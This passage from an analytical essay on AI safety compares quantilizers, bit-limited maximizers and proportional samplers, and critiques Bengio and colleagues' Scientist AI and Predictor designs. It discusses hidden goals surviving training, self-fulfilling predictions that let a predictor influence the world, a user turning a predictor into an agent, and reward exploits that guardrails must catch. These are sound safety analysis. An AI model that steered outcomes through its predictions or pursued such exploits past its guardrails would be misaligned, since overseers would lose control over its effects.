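A low score is only weak evidence of safety. The researchers might have overlooked the variable that the system pursues, and the score can change in new situations. The measure also gives the same score to a system that reliably minimizes a utility and one that reliably maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on a small grid world with a cliff, where scores fell toward zero as they made the policies more random.

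### A quantilizer as a maximizer with few bits

Another argument for the optimizer label is based on how much information a system can put into its choice. On this argument, a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer whose output is limited to log2(1/q) bits, plus or minus a constant. The value of log2(1/q) is 10 bits for q = 1/1024 and about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1.

Suppose the base distribution generates strategies by writing random computer programs, so that an n-bit program has a probability of about 2^−n. The best strategy that a maximizer can express in n bits then has at least roughly that probability. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2^−n must therefore choose that strategy or one at least as good.

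In the other direction, suppose we use a pseudorandom number generator to draw a long, fixed list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in 2^n of these strategies belongs to the top fraction 2^−n, so the first should appear around position 2^n. A maximizer can specify that position in roughly n bits, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer's cutoff.

People who make this argument conclude that quantilizers fail as a safety method. AI safety researchers had already considered keeping a powerful system safe by restricting its output, and mostly found this unsatisfactory.

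However, the argument depends heavily on the base distribution. Suppose we want a robot to make coffee. Almost all random motor commands leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q to make any coffee, and the corresponding maximizer has many bits it can use to do something unexpected. If the base distribution instead imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a 25 percent quantilizer already does better than they do. The corresponding maximizer has two bits, which it can use only to choose among about four human attempts. Two bits are much less worrying when every option is something a person would plausibly do.

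The equivalence also concerns how well the two systems perform, not how much harm they might do. Nothing keeps a maximizer close to human behavior if it can write its own short program. If it must instead choose from 1/q random draws from the base, it is doing best-of-n sampling, which has the same limit on rare harms as the quantilizer.

A proportional sampler has no bit limit that a designer sets in advance. Its largest density ratio, in bits, is log2(R_max/E_0[R]), which is 0.68 for the four objects with a uniform base. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions and an exploit worth a million, it is 9.96 bits. An unrestricted maximizer needs 9.97 bits to pick out one action in 1,000, so the sampler is practically unlimited in that example.

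### Sampling theories instead of plans

Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the Scientist AI in 2025, have a different defense, which depends mostly on what the system samples. They define a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They argue that a classifier trained in the standard way to give its data a high probability has no such preference, but that artificially giving one class twice the weight would give it one.

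They put the Scientist AI in the same category as the standard classifier. Its prior and data determine one correct probability for each question, so a perfectly trained system cannot choose an answer based on how it would affect the world. Training adjusts only the network's parameters, using a fixed dataset, whereas a reward-maximizing agent gets more reward by changing its surroundings.

This is a fair reply to the argument from retargetability. A posterior over theories doesn't assign rewards to outcomes, so there are no such rewards to reshuffle. In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues add that the posterior stays the same if we relabel future outcomes in a way that preserves the prior. Someone could still steer the system by choosing the prior or the data with a harmful outcome in mind, but they leave this case out of their analysis.

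The training objective does not determine a unique answer in two cases. If a question assumes something impossible, its conditional probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the objective. The 2025 proposal has a second system reject such questions. The other case is a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose that announcing a 5 percent chance of a bank run keeps customers calm, so that the chance is 5 percent, while announcing 90 percent causes a panic that makes 90 percent correct. Either announcement would be accurate, and a system that could choose between them would have real influence. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each announcement, and separate code, which people can inspect, chooses among those that would be accurate if made. This moves the choice outside the network but does not eliminate it.

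The 2026 paper also concedes that a unique optimum is not enough to rule out hidden goals, because real training stops short of the optimum. Its second requirement is therefore that no part of training may reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Even choosing between two saved versions by their accuracy after release would break this requirement, because a Predictor can become more accurate by making the world more predictable.

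From this requirement they argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They group possible Predictors by how far they are from the optimum and prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is a limit on how much training can increase that share. For example, they imagine a harm that needs 10,000 separate misjudgments, 100 for each of 100 users of a mental health chatbot. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given misjudgment, and the misjudgments were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all.

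The inequality is easy to accept, and the safety case depends on both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues give informal reasons for this but have not shown that R_shell is small in any specific scenario. They say the theorem does not assume that misjudgments are independent, but the tiny number in their illustration depends on that assumption. Independence is doubtful, because a single flaw in a network could cause thousands of misjudgments at once.

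The Predictor returns a probability, not a randomly chosen answer, so this argument does not rely on random outputs. When the objects are theories, sampling only estimates an average over too many theories to list, and calculating that average exactly would be just as safe. The benefit comes from keeping every plausible theory in the average. When the objects are plans, someone carries out the sampled plan, so the randomness affects what happens in the world.

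The 2025 proposal warns that if people ask the system for plans, sampling the most probable ones "might mimic reward maximization", with similar dangers. It also notes that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer. Even the purely scientific use involves some actions, because the proposal includes a GFlowNet that samples experiments, favoring those expected to reveal more about which theory is right. A guardrail, a separate check on the system's outputs, is supposed to reject dangerous or unethical experiments.

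A system that only predicts can also turn into a planner through the questions people ask. Suppose someone asks which plan a person probably followed, given that the plan succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success),

which is proportional sampling with the prior over plans as the base and the chance of success as the reward. Because that chance cannot exceed 1, no plan becomes more than 1/P(success) times as likely as it was under the prior. For a task at which people succeed half the time, the factor is at most 2, so the answers stay close to ordinary human behavior. For a goal that people reach once in a million attempts, the factor can be a million. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers.

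Their main safeguard is to use the predictions to check plans that come from elsewhere. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the surrounding software compares the forecast with fixed safety thresholds. The software can then let the agent proceed, request further checks or human approval, or block the patch and switch to a safer fallback.

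Most of the safety in this arrangement comes from the guardrail's averaging over theories. If one of 1,000 plans is an exploit with a million times the reward of any other, a proportional sampler proposes it almost as reliably as a maximizer does. The guardrail can block the exploit whichever agent proposes it, provided that a sufficiently probable theory predicts the harm.

Sampling plans in proportion to reward adds much protection against an exploit only when the exploit's reward is small compared with the total reward of the other plans. To rely on this, a developer would need to know in advance how wrong any plan's reward could be.
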